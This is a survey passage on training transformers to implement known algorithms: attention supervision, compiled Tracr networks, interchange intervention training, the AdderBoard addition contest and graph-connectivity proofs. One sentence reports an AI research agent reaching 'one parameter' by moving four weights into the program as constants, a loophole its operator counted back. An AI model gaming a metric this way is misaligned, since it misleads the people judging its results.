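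## Supervising attention patterns and internal variables directly

In the graph experiments, training on execution traces did not make the networks follow the algorithm's steps. Other researchers have constrained a network's internals more tightly, for instance by giving attention heads target patterns or by testing how the answer changes when an internal value is replaced.

### Attention patterns as training targets

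Weiss and colleagues found that transformers trained on answers alone mostly had attention patterns unlike the RASP program's. To check that a transformer could run the programs, they took three of the harder tasks and added the program's attention patterns to the training targets. The tasks were *double histogram* (counting, for each token, the distinct tokens that occur as often as it does), *sort* (putting the tokens in order), and *most frequent* (listing the distinct tokens from most to least common, with ties broken by position).

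Take double histogram on the input "abbc", with a start token § in front. In the first layer of the program, one head attends from each position to § and to every copy of that position's own token. For either "b", the target pattern is:

| § | a | b | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The share of attention on § is 1/(count + 1), so the MLP can recover the count of 2. In the second layer, each position attends to § and to the first occurrence of every token with the same count. For "a" these tokens are "a" and "c", so the share on § is again 1/3 and the output is 2. For "b" the only such token is "b", so the share is 1/2 and the output is 1. The full output is 2, 1, 1, 2.

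The loss adds the squared differences between the actual and target patterns to the usual cross-entropy. Weiss and colleagues multiplied the added term by 100 because it was otherwise very small. They trained one transformer per task this way:

| Task | Answers only, best of four runs | Answers and attention patterns, one run |
|---|---|---|
| Double histogram | 99.58% | 99.9% |
| Sort | 99.96% | 99.0% |
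| Most frequent | 95.99% | 99.9% |

The learned attention patterns looked much like the program's on all three tasks, although the evidence is heatmaps for individual inputs rather than a score. The accuracies are only loosely comparable because the runs with attention targets lasted 250 epochs instead of 100, and the sorting runs used alphabets of different sizes. The longer training may explain part of the gain on the "most frequent" task.

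Attention targets determine which positions a head attends to, but not what it copies from them or what the MLP does with the result. Still, these transformers learned all their weights by gradient descent, whereas Shaw and colleagues trained only the MLP on ALTA's traces.

### Compressing a compiled network

Lindner and colleagues started from the other end, with a network that already ran the program. Tracr's separate dimensions for every variable make compiled networks large and sparse. To compress one, they froze all its weights and trained a single matrix W that maps the original D dimensions to a smaller number d. Every component writes to the smaller residual stream through W and reads from it through the transpose of W. The loss has one term for the answers and one for the layers:

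loss = answer loss + Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − ĥᵢ‖²

Here hᵢ is the output of layer i in the compiled network and ĥᵢ is the output of the same layer in the compressed one.

The program that computes the fraction of tokens equal to "x" shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss of accuracy. In an 8-dimensional version, the variables the program needs mostly kept their own dimensions. The codes for irrelevant tokens disappeared, and the position codes shared the remaining space.

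The result was different for sorting. The Tracr program for sorting distinct numbers computes each number's target position by counting how many numbers are no larger, then moves the number there. For the input 3, 1, 2, the target positions are 3, 1 and 2. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the compiled ones, where 1 means the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the gap to the target position, which the compiled network stores as a one-hot vector and the compressed network seems to store as a number along a single dimension. The encodings differed even though the loss penalized any difference between the two networks' layer outputs and training could change only W.

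The compressed network apparently still follows the program's steps, computing a target position and using it to move the numbers. But its vectors do not match the compiled ones, so Tracr's labels no longer describe them exactly. Whether it still runs the program therefore depends on whether one compares steps or vectors. A fairer test of the steps would accept any encoding of them.

### Swapping values between two inputs

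Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned such a test into a training method, *interchange intervention training*. It works as follows:

1. Choose a variable in the program and the part of the network that should hold it.
2. Run the program and the network on one input, the source, and record that variable and that part's values.
3. Run both on another input, the base, but put in the recorded values from the source.
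4. Train the network to give the answer that the program gives after the same swap.

The researcher decides where the network stores the variable, but not how the network encodes it. The gradient passes through both runs, so training also changes how the network computes the value moved between them.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network for logical AND. The program stores the inputs x₁ and x₂ in two variables and outputs 1 if both are 1. The network should hold these variables in h₁ and h₂:

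```
h1 = 0.45*x1 + 0.05*x2
h2 = 0.05*x1 + 0.50*x2
output = h1 + h2 - 1
```

A positive output means "true". The input (1, 1) gives 0.05 and the other three inputs give negative numbers, so the network is correct on every input. But it makes a mistake when we swap the first variable, using (1, 0) as the source and (0, 1) as the base. The program then has a 1 from each, so its output is "true". The network has h₁ = 0.45 from the source and h₂ = 0.50 from the base, and its output is −0.05, which means "false". No ordinary input produces this pair of values, so the mistake never affects the network's accuracy.

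One gradient step on this swap raises the 0.45 weight to 0.5012 and the 0.50 weight to 0.5512, and slightly changes the bias and the output weights. The table lists every combination for which the program answers "true".

| Input that supplies h₁ | Input that supplies h₂ | Output before the step | Output after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.18 |
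| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.18 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | −0.05 | 0.13 |

Before the step, the network is wrong on three of these combinations. Each can arise from swapping either h₁ or h₂, so 6 of the 32 possible swaps fail and the *interchange intervention accuracy* is 81.25%. After the step, this accuracy is 100%, and the network still answers all four inputs correctly.

If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the chosen parts of the network play the same causal role as the program's variables. For larger tasks one can only sample pairs, which gives an estimate rather than a guarantee. Geiger and colleagues also tested the method on images, navigation commands and pairs of sentences. It generalized better than training the network with an added classifier that predicts the variables from its internal vectors. Such a classifier can succeed even if the network never uses the value it predicts,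 whereas a swap shows whether the value affects the answer.

### Training networks to implement Tracr programs

Interchange intervention training never swaps the parts of the network that have no assigned variable, so a spare attention head could do some of the computation without affecting the loss. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) fixes this with a strict version of the training, which also swaps the unassigned parts and trains the network to keep its original, correct answer when they are swapped.

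InterpBench uses strict interchange intervention training to build 86 transformers for testing interpretability tools, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. Each compiled attention head is matched to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new network, which usually has more heads than the program needs. Training starts without any compiled weights. The compiled network only supplies the correct outputs, both for ordinary runs and for runs where activations are swapped in from another input.

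Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result on 100% of the validation examples. The other 69 reached at least 99.9% on swaps of assigned parts and 99.6% on swaps of unassigned ones. Without the strict term, unassigned parts often affected the answer.

These numbers do not give a success rate, because Gupta and colleagues do not report how many programs they tried and dropped. In shorter runs on seven tasks, results for some varied widely with the random seed. Many of the 69 programs are very simple and double, square or round each number separately, so the network needs no information from other positions. Others are harder, such as reversing a sequence or replacing each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the sequence.

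The trained weights are distributed very differently from the compiled ones. For the program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, Gupta and colleagues compared histograms of the weight values using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical histograms. The divergence was 0.16 between the strictly trained network and an ordinarily trained one, 6.87 between the compiled network and the ordinary one, and 9.83 between the compiled and strictly trained networks. Most compiled weights are exactly zero, while trained weights are spread around zero. A histogram doesn't show which weight sits where, but the difference is large enough to make clear that ordinary-looking weights are no evidence that a network has failed to learn the compiled program.

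Even when a network has perfect swap scores, its unassigned parts may still contribute to the output. Gupta and colleagues replaced all the unassigned parts at once with their average values. In the network for the fraction of "x" tokens, no output stayed within 0.05 of its original value, and only 84% stayed within 0.25. Networks that choose among categories kept between 63% and 100% accuracy. Replacing so many parts can push a network into states it has never been in, so the drop may overstate their role. But swapping one part at a time can miss a spare head that takes over when another fails. For the later 69 networks, Gupta and colleagues therefore swapped about half of the unassigned parts at once, chosen at random.

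### Architectures that can only learn programs

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts the architecture instead of training on internal targets, so that any learned weights convert exactly into a Python program. The residual stream consists of named variables in separate dimensions, as in Tracr. Each attention head learns which variable to use for its query, its key and its value. A table maps each query value to one key value, and the head copies from the nearest position with that key value. Other heads count matches, and every MLP is a lookup table for two variables.

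All these choices are discrete, and gradient descent needs something continuous. Friedman and colleagues therefore give each option i a trainable score φᵢ and use soft weights during training:

weight of option i = exp((φᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((φⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

Here gᵢ is random noise, redrawn at each step, and τ is a temperature that falls from 3 to 0.01. Suppose two options have totals φ + g of 1 and 0.5. At τ = 3, their weights are about 0.54 and 0.46, so both get a training signal. At τ = 0.01, the option with the higher total gets almost all the weight. After training, the option with the highest score becomes part of the program.

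In one small experiment, this produced a compact program from training on answers alone. The input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, as in "a1b2b2a", and the network must output the number that followed the same letter earlier, here 1. The learned program has two heads. One copies the previous token to each position, so the position of the "1" also holds an "a". The other attends to a position whose copied letter matches the current letter, and copies the number there. The program was right on every test example.

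Friedman and colleagues also trained on the RASP tasks of Weiss and colleagues, with inputs of at most 8 tokens, or 16 for the two bracket tasks. The table gives the best accuracy over several sizes and random starts.

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Histogram | 100% |
| Sort | 99.83% |
| Reverse | 99.79% |
| Brackets, one type | 99.30% |
| Brackets, two types | 99.09% |
| Double histogram | 98.40% |
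| Most frequent | 75.69% |

Accuracy fell on longer inputs and larger alphabets, and in the hardest setting it was more than 50 points below that of a standard transformer. Accurate programs were not necessarily simple. The RASP solutions for sort and reverse need two layers with one head each, while the best learned programs used three layers with eight heads. A learned sorting program of about 300 lines relied on rules of thumb. One of its heads attended to a 1 when filling the early positions and to a 4 when filling later ones, which made the right answer more likely but did not sort the input.

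Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the optimizer, because they can write a perfect program in the same restricted form for many of the tasks. On the "most frequent" task, the architecture may also be partly responsible. The RASP solution sorts the tokens by how often they occur, which requires "less than" comparisons between numbers. A head that assigns a single key value to each query value cannot easily make these comparisons. The optimizer is a more convincing explanation where a task has a perfect program in the restricted form but training finds a different one.

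### Compiled programs inside a language model

Recent work has moved from toy transformers to a pretrained language model. Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, trained GPT-2-large, a language model from 2019, to imitate Tracr networks for three tasks: adding two numbers, counting the letter x in a text, and checking whether each type of bracket balances. A trained linear map W translates the model's internal vectors into the compiled network's variables, and the loss is

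loss = answer loss + average over layers of (1 − cos(W hᵢ, cᵢ)) + drift

where hᵢ is the language model's vector after layer i and cᵢ is the compiled network's. The drift term keeps the model's predictions on ordinary text close to those of the original. After the last supervised layer, the training procedure also replaces everything that W cannot read with the corresponding part from another example, so that the model has to get its answer from the translated variables.

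On new examples like those used in training, the model scored 99.9% on brackets, 99.2% on counting and 95.0% on addition. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same drift term scored at least 99.7% on each. Tests on inputs unlike the training examples are more informative, because the compiled programs would solve some of these perfectly and fail on others, and a model that ran the programs should do the same.

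| Test | Would the compiled program solve it? | With the compiled program as a target | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets, last one missing | Yes | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Brackets, up to three times as many | No | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Brackets, a new type | No | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| Counting, only x's | Yes | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting, every y replaced by z | Yes | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Counting, up to three times as long | No | 2.8% | 3.5% |
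| Addition, carrying through every digit | Yes | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Addition, four digits | No | 0.9% | 6.6% |

The model and the program do not succeed on the same inputs. On counting, the model fails almost completely when a z replaces every y, although the program ignores both letters. On brackets, it handles a type for which the program has no variables. The supervision clearly helped on brackets, but each result comes from a single random seed, and the correct answer in the missing-bracket test is always "no", which favours a model biased towards that answer.

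Vergara-Browne and Soto also tested whether the model uses the translated variables. On the bracket task, adding noise to the dimensions that hold the program's answer did more damage than adding equally strong noise to random dimensions. This shows that the model relies on the stored answer, but it doesn't show that the model, like the program, computes that answer from the stored counts. Swapping a count between two inputs would test that, and they suggest building on Geiger and colleagues' method in future work.

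### Programs with parts left open

Tracr and ALTA can only compile complete programs. *Compiling to transformers*, an ICML 2026 paper, removes this restriction with a language called Cajal. A Cajal program may contain free variables, names it uses but never defines. The compiler turns the program into part of a transformer, and gradient descent then trains the network around it.

For this to work, gradients have to pass through the compiled part, and an if-statement normally blocks them because its output jumps from one branch to the other. One remedy is to treat the condition as a number c between 0 and 1 and to mix the branches. "If c, reverse the sequence x, otherwise leave it alone" then becomes

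output = c · reverse(x) + (1 − c) · x

which has a slope with respect to c. If c is a free variable, training has to work out from examples when to reverse. Earlier papers on Cajal developed the compilation for simpler networks. Velez-Ginorio, in *Compiling to Linear Neurons*, reports that networks connected to compiled neurons learn faster and from less data, and *Compiling to Recurrent Neurons* (2025) adds loops that repeat a step a given number of times.

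The transformer experiment compiles a conditional reversal program into an attention head, and the trained network learns to use it. Learning to use a known solution that is already in place is much easier for gradient descent than finding that solution.

Training therefore gets more help in Cajal than in InterpBench, where every weight had to be learned. InterpBench's successes show that gradient descent can reach a faithful solution if the loss rewards the right internal behaviour, so if ordinary training missed those programs, the architecture would not be the reason. They do not show that gradient descent would reach such a solution from answers alone. On double histogram, even the best of Weiss and colleagues' answer-only runs did not match the program's attention patterns.

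## Ten-digit addition with hand-set and with trained weights

In early 2026, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher, asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer they could that adds two ten-digit numbers. Claude Code came back with 6,080 parameters and Codex with 1,644. He then turned the task into AdderBoard, a public contest with one table for trained weights and another for hand-set ones. (ALTA has an addition program too, but Shaw and colleagues only compiled it and did not train a network on the task.)

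To qualify, a network must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. It must contain self-attention and write the answer one digit at a time, with each digit fed back as input for the next. The code around the network must be generic, so it cannot pair up digits or pass carries. Entrants may choose the architecture and the input format, including the order of the digits. They may use any training method for the trained table that would also work on other tasks.

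The contest ranks entries by number of distinct parameters. A matrix that the network uses in two places counts once. The total includes learned position encodings but not fixed ones.

### How a small hand-set adder works

Several entries write all numbers with the lowest digit first. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) had recommended this order because each digit of the answer then depends only on the two digits in its column and the carry. In the usual order, the network writes the highest digit first, and that digit can depend on every column to its right. On three-digit addition, accuracy in the usual order levelled off slightly above 85%, even with 10,000 training examples, while networks that wrote the lowest digit first jumped to perfect accuracy.

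Arch222's one-layer design in *Handwritten Strict Transformer Adder* uses this order. Codex wrote all of it. The network has vectors of three numbers, four attention heads and four hidden units in its MLP. Its 24-token input is a 0, the first number reversed, two more 0s, the second number reversed, and a final 0.

This layout keeps all the distances fixed. When the model predicts any digit of the answer, the matching digits of the first and second numbers are 22 and 10 positions before the latest token, and the digits of the previous column are 23 and 11 positions before it. Each head can therefore attend a fixed distance back, which is easy with *rotary position encoding* (RoPE). RoPE rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position, so their dot product depends on the distance between them. The extra 0s stand in for missing digits before the first column and after the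 last.

The MLP then has to work out the carry. Call the current digits a and b, the previous column's digits a′ and b′, and the digit that the network has just written z′. The quantity u = a′ + b′ − z′ is 9 or 10 if the previous column produced a carry, and −1 or 0 if it did not. Arch222's entry uses a smoother kind of hidden unit, but four ReLU units are enough for the calculation:

```
carry    = (max(0, u - 2) - max(0, u - 7)) / 5
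s        = a + b + u/10
overflow = (max(0, s - 9.2) - max(0, s - 9.7)) / 0.5
digit    = a + b + carry - 10*overflow
```

The second line lets a single layer compute both thresholds. The overflow depends on the carry, which is not available until the layer finishes, but s is never more than 0.1 below the true column total. Totals of 9 or less give an s of at most 9, and totals of 10 or more give at least 9.9. The table shows the computation for 47 + 58.

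| Step | a, b | a′, b′ | z′ | u | Carry | s | Overflow | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 8 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 4, 5 | 7, 8 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 4, 5 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The digits, read from the bottom up, are 0105. Step 3 shows why the network needs the digit it has just written. The digits 4 and 5 add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if one came in. For 42 + 57, the network would have written 9 in that column, so u would be 0 and there would be no carry.

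Finally, the read-out has to turn the computed number into a choice among ten tokens. Many of the hand-set entries use a parabola for this:

score(v) = digit · v − v²/2

When the computed digit is 5, the token 5 scores 12.5 and the tokens 4 and 6 each score 12, so the nearest digit gets the highest score.

The smallest reported design has five parameters. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes an AI research agent that produced it in a single eight-minute run that cost $1.05. The design has two heads, represents each digit by one number, and gets its carries only from the digits already written. Its position code repeats every 11 positions, so if matching digits of the two numbers are 11 positions apart, they get the same code and one head can read both. The network got all 10,010 sums right in each of three versions of the contest's test, which used different random pairs.

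Litzenberger's *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes another hand-set network, which has 36 parameters and uses a very different algorithm. It stores the whole sum as a single number and writes the highest digit first. In the first layer, attention to a few marker tokens shrinks tenfold with every position, which gives each digit its power of ten. The second layer averages the scaled digits, counting those already written as negative, so the result is proportional to what remains to be written. The network then chooses the largest digit that fits into the remainder. Storing the sum this way takes at least 11 decimal digits of precision. Ordinary 32-bit numbers have about seven, so the design needs 64-bit (double-precision) numbers.

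### From 311 trained parameters to 57

Both records fell quickly:

| 2026 | Hand-set | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Late February | 36 | 311 |
| April, contest tables | 10 | 62 |
| Smallest reported | 5 (October) | 57 (March) |

Zarechnev developed the 57-parameter network with Claude and describes it in *MicroAdder* (2026). The April table lists only his earlier 67-parameter network. He started from another contestant's 242-parameter network, looked for patterns in the trained weights, built them into the architecture, and trained again from random weights.

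Replacing a matrix with the product of two thin ones saves parameters and limits the matrix's rank. *MicroAdder* replaces a 5 × 5 matrix in the attention head with a column of five numbers times a row of five, which takes 10 parameters instead of 25. Papailiopoulos's page describes a similar rank-3 factorization as the most important trick for trained entries, including the one with 311 parameters.

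Another is to *tie* weights, which means using one matrix in several places. Zarechnev's last step, from 67 to 57 parameters, used one 2 × 5 matrix to compute the attention head's values, the MLP's output and the final scores. He had noticed that all three used much the same part of the residual stream.

The digit embeddings can also follow a formula. *MicroAdder* places the ten digits on an arc of a circle:

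embedding(d) = (A cos(start + d · stride), A sin(start + d · stride))

This takes three parameters, while a table with two numbers per digit takes 20. The 62-parameter record, by the contestant tbukic, also uses an arc. Its 89-parameter predecessor had three-dimensional embeddings. A table of ten such embeddings takes 30 parameters, so replacing it with three saves 27, which is the difference in size between the two models.

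An arc also suits addition. The average of the points for digits p and q is

A cos((p − q) · stride/2) · (cos φ, sin φ), with φ = start + (p + q) · stride/2

The direction φ depends only on the sum p + q, so an attention head that attends equally to two digits outputs a vector whose direction encodes their sum. Averaging the digits can also shorten the vector, but by at most 18% in the trained network, where the digits span about 69 degrees.

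*67 Parameters. Perfect Addition* describes how Zarechnev's earlier network uses this. The network's attention depends only on positions and averages the two digits in a column roughly equally. Two hidden units then detect whether the digits add up to 10 or more. So training arrived at the same three stages as the hand-set design: digit alignment, a threshold, and a read-out tied to the embeddings.

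However, that description leaves out part of the carry. A threshold on the sum of two digits gives the wrong answer for 47 + 58, where 4 + 5 produces a carry only because 7 + 8 did. The network passed every test, so it must use more information than the sum of the two digits. Zarechnev reports that the 57-parameter network gets the carry from the digits already written. If he is right, training found the same source for the carry that the hand-set design uses. He bases this on the trained weights, and replacing a written digit with a different one would test it directly.

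### Carries and curricula

Long carries are hard to learn from random sums because they are rare. A carry passes through a column only if the column's two digits add to 9, which happens one time in ten. About three in 10,000 random pairs contain a carry that passes through four or more columns. For the same reason, the contest's test hardly checks long carries, apart from ten fixed edge cases.

Zarechnev's remedy was a *curriculum*, a training set whose composition changes over time. At first, 80% of the examples had many carries. For the 67-parameter network, Zarechnev phased these examples out between steps 15,000 and 45,000. The numbers also started short and grew longer.

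The fade follows a fixed schedule because an earlier version failed. That version removed the carry-rich examples whenever more than 90% of digits were right. Accuracy then dropped, the examples came back, accuracy rose, and the cycle repeated.

About one in ten random seeds succeeded at 75 parameters with the old curriculum, while all three seeds succeeded at 74 with the new one. Zarechnev describes this as a rise from about 10% to 100%. If the true rate were still 10%, the chance of three successes in a row would be only one in 1,000, so the improvement is almost certainly real. But three successes are also compatible with a true rate of 40%. The share of carry-rich examples rose from 30% to 80% when the fade rule changed, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. He lists only one working seed each for the 67- and 57-parameter networks.

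Training the 57-parameter network takes about five minutes. For most of that time it gets many individual digits right but almost no complete sums. Around step 44,000 of 60,000, accuracy on complete sums rises abruptly, a late jump that researchers call *grokking*. A contestant who had stopped at step 40,000 could have concluded that the architecture was too small.

### What the gap measures

Zarechnev attributes the difference between the two records to gradient descent having to find the solution without being given it in advance. He estimates the difference as a factor of 1.43, the ratio of his trained network's 57 parameters to a hand-set network's 40. The factor would be 5.7 against the ten parameters in the April table and 11.4 against Ganesan's five. His trained network is the same in all three comparisons, so the factor depends as much on the ingenuity of the people and agents who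 set weights by hand as on training.

The counting rules also favour hand-set weights. Litzenberger's network has 95 nonzero weights, but the count of 36 omits identity mappings and counts a value once even if it is used in several places. A later version of the same project, *TinyAdder*, has only nine parameters because it generates its weights from a few numbers, which pushes the rules, according to its description. Arch222 counts 22 parameters in his model, but the contest lists an entry of his with the same dimensions at 31.

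In the session after its five-parameter design, Ganesan's agent reached "one parameter" in two and a half minutes by moving four weights into the program as constants. Ganesan counted those constants as parameters, which brought the total back to five. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, the rules of a similar contest, closes some of these loopholes by counting frozen parameters and most stored constants.

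Tying weights also lowers the parameter count of a trained network, but the contestant has to choose the ties before training. Someone who sets weights by hand can finish the solution first and then count equal weights once. Five distinct numbers can therefore describe a network with many more connections, so the count is a poor measure of how much a training run would have to find.

Training would struggle to reach some hand-set solutions for numerical reasons. Litzenberger's solution and a 33-parameter entry both use double precision, and the 33-parameter entry also has a factor of e⁸⁰ (about 5 × 10³⁴) inside the softmax. Litzenberger doubts that training could find his solution, partly because its large output scores would probably make training unstable. But the three smallest hand-set entries in the April table list neither double precision nor such large factors, so these numerical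 problems may not apply to them.

The trained records also don't establish how small a network gradient descent can train. Several contestants saw accuracy collapse below about 800 parameters, but better factorizations later lowered the record to 311 parameters and then further. Restricting the attention output to rank 1 gave 0.08% accuracy in Zarechnev's 170-parameter network, yet the same restriction worked at 74 parameters. A training run may fail because of one unsuitable choice elsewhere in the architecture or the curriculum.

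The successful runs in the trained table owe much to human and AI designers as well as to optimizers. In *MicroAdder*, digits in the same column of the two inputs and the answer share a position code, which builds in much of the alignment that training would otherwise have to find. Zarechnev took the network's method of turning queries relative to keys from a hand-set network. Another contestant obtained a 275-parameter network by truncating the matrices of the 311-parameter one.

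The contest does show that gradient descent can learn ten-digit addition with very few parameters. The networks that failed to find the solution for parity or SCAN had thousands of times as many. The remaining gap between hand-set and trained weights concerns only the most compact solutions. A contestant who wants a working adder can add parameters. The first two trained entries came from AI agents that had done little more than try different sizes and formats.

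Liu (2026), in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, compares hand-set and trained weights within one project. His network replaces attention with a convolution, which takes a weighted sum over neighbouring columns, so it would not qualify for AdderBoard. He worked out a solution by hand that uses about ten parameters. Three convolution weights in the ratio 1:10:100 combine each column with the two before it, and five ReLU units extract the digit and the carry. He estimated that it would be right 99.5% of the time and fail only on runs of three carries.

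The network that Liu trained successfully had 181 parameters. He says it needed the extra size because weights of such different magnitudes are hard to learn, and because ReLU units can start out switched off for every input, which leaves them without a gradient. The trained network still learned weights in roughly the ratio 1:10:100, so training could find the central idea of the hand-set solution, at least when the network had extra parameters. Liu does not report training the ten-parameter version.

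### Training a hand-set architecture from random weights

The direct test would be to train the exact architecture of a hand-set entry, with the same weight ties and numerical precision, from random weights. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The contest entries don't supply one either, since no trained entry in the April tables has the same dimensions as a hand-set one.

Ganesan's network would be a good candidate because five parameters are few enough to explore thoroughly. One could train it from thousands of random starts, with and without a carry-heavy curriculum, and compare the final losses with the loss at the hand-set weights. If most runs ended at a higher loss, the optimizer would be the cause of the failure. If they ended at a lower loss but gave wrong sums, the cause would be the objective or the training data. One could also start training at increasing distances from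 the hand-set weights to find out how close a run must start to succeed.

Gradient descent may struggle to find such designs because their sharp attention and thresholds, like the clipped units in ALTA's compiled networks, have wide flat regions with no gradient. A random start that attends strongly to the wrong digits would therefore get very little signal to correct it. Larger networks have more heads and hidden units, and only some of them need to start in a useful place. Training the hand-set architecture at several widths, with everything else unchanged, would show how much of this spare capacity gradient descent needs.

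## Graph connectivity, where the right data lead training to the known algorithm

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) wrote down weights that let a transformer decide, for every pair of nodes in a graph, whether a path connects them. They also trained the same architecture from random weights, a test that is missing for the smallest hand-set adders. Training came close to the known solution once they removed from the training data the graphs that the network had too few layers to solve.

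### Powers of the adjacency matrix

The adjacency matrix A of a graph with n nodes is an n × n table with a 1 in row i and column j if an edge joins nodes i and j. Ye and colleagues also put a 1 in every diagonal entry, which lets a walk stay at a node for a step. Entry (i, j) of the power Aᵏ then counts the k-step walks from i to j, and it is positive exactly when the shortest path from i to j has at most k edges.

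The example graph has five nodes in a row, 1–2–3–4–5. The table shows the first row of each power of its adjacency matrix, which counts the walks that start at node 1.

| | To node 1 | To node 2 | To node 3 | To node 4 | To node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A² | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A³ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| A⁴ | 9 | 12 | 9 | 4 | 1 |

Each power of A reaches one node further. A network that multiplied by A once per layer would need four layers for this graph, but attention can cover longer distances in a single layer.

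### A transformer that triples its reach

The proof uses a simplified architecture, the *Disentangled Transformer*. An ordinary layer adds its output to the residual stream, while a layer here appends its output as new columns, so nothing is overwritten. The state h has one row per node and starts as h₀ = [I, A], where I is the identity matrix. Each layer computes

new columns = (1/n) · ReLU(h W hᵀ) · h

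W is the layer's only trained matrix. The layer has no MLP and uses ReLU instead of softmax. After the last layer, the network sums all the n × n blocks of h, and a positive entry means "connected".

The known solution sets every W to the identity. In the first layer, h₀h₀ᵀ equals I + A², and multiplying by h₀ gives [I + A², A + A³], so the highest power is now A³. In the five-node example, node 1 attends to node 3 because both have an edge to node 2, and it copies node 3's edge to node 4. The final scores for node 1 are 3.6, 2.6, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so a one-layer network identifies node 1's connection to every node except node 5.

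A second layer does the same with a reach of three. A node attends to nodes up to six steps away and copies what they have within three steps, which makes nine. With L layers, the reach is 3ᴸ. The *diameter* of a graph is the longest of its shortest paths, and for a graph in several pieces Ye and colleagues take the largest diameter of any piece. Two layers therefore solve every graph with a diameter of at most nine, such as a chain of ten nodes. (The graph attention networks that learned breadth-first search covered only one edge per step.)

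No other choice of nonnegative weights reaches further. Suppose some layer gives a positive score to two nodes in separate pieces of a graph. The network then makes the same mistake on a new graph that contains a copy of the few edges responsible and arranges the remaining nodes in a chain of 3ᴸ + 1 steps. If no layer makes this mistake, information spreads at most three times as far with each layer, so the network fails to detect that the two ends of such a chain are connected. The new graph must have enough nodes for both the copied edges and the chain, and (7/3) · 3ᴸ + 2 are enough, which is 9 for one layer, 23 for two and 65 for three.

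Trained networks had the same distance limits, although Ye and colleagues allowed negative weights. A two-layer network trained on random 24-node graphs was at least 99% accurate only for connected pairs up to 9 steps apart, and a three-layer network trained on 64-node graphs only for pairs up to 27 steps apart. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 steps.

### An algorithmic part and a heuristic part

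The names of the nodes carry no information about connectivity, so relabelling the nodes should only relabel the answers. Ye and colleagues assume that every layer respects this symmetry, not just the network as a whole. They prove that, with nonnegative weights, each n × n block of W must then have the form

aI + bJ

where J is the matrix of all ones. Each block thus has one value on its diagonal and another everywhere else. For a one-layer network on eight-node graphs, this reduces the 256 entries of W to eight free numbers.

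The aI terms are the algorithmic part. They compare two nodes by the nodes that both can reach, which is how the known solution builds up powers of A. The bJ terms are the heuristic part. Applied to A on both sides, J gives

(A J Aᵀ)ᵢⱼ = dᵢ · dⱼ

where dᵢ is the degree of node i, the number of its edges, including the one to itself. In deeper layers, the heuristic also multiplies the numbers of longer walks that start at each node. It uses how many neighbours two nodes have but ignores whether they have any in common.

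In a graph of two separate triangles, every node has degree 3, counting its edge to itself, so the heuristic gives every pair a score of 9, even pairs in different triangles. The algorithmic part computes A², whose entry for a pair is 3 if the two nodes are in the same triangle and 0 otherwise. The heuristic does better on random graphs, because nodes with many edges usually belong to the same large connected component.

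### Which graphs strengthen which part

The proof uses a loss that turns the score Z of a pair into a probability of being connected, p = 1 − exp(−αZ), and applies cross-entropy. Let D be the rate at which a pair's score rises as the heuristic weights grow. D is never negative. The slope of the average loss along the heuristic weights is then

slope = α · average of [ Σ D over unconnected pairs − Σ D · (1 − p)/p over connected pairs ]

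Gradient descent shrinks the heuristic weights if the slope is positive and enlarges them if it is negative. An unconnected pair always pushes the weights down with a factor of 1, while a connected pair pushes them up with a factor of (1 − p)/p, which is 9 when p is 0.1 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

At the start of training, most connected pairs have a low p, so both parts grow. In a one-layer experiment, this phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 steps. After that, the outcome depends on the diameters of the training graphs.

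If every connected pair is within reach, the algorithmic part can bring all of them close to p = 1, and their gradients fade. The unconnected pairs still produce gradients that shrink the heuristic weights to zero. They don't shrink the algorithmic weights, because the algorithmic part never raises the score of an unconnected pair. If a connected pair is out of reach, the algorithmic part leaves its score at zero however large the algorithmic weights become. The pair's gradient then stays large until the heuristic raises its score.

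Besides low diameter, the training set needs graphs with more than one connected component. In a graph with only one component, every pair of nodes is connected, so training on it never penalizes the heuristic.

This failure starts with the architecture, which has too few layers for some of the training graphs. The known solution gives almost no probability to connected pairs that are too far apart for it to detect. Its loss on those pairs is so high that other weights have a lower training loss overall, so even a perfect optimizer would not end at the known solution.

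The theorem is narrower than this argument. It covers gradient descent on the exact average over all random graphs, with weight decay, nonnegative weights and a symmetric start. It says that if training ends at a point where the push from unconnected pairs outweighs the pull from connected ones, the heuristic weights there are zero. Ye and colleagues assume this condition and do not derive it from the diameters in the training data.

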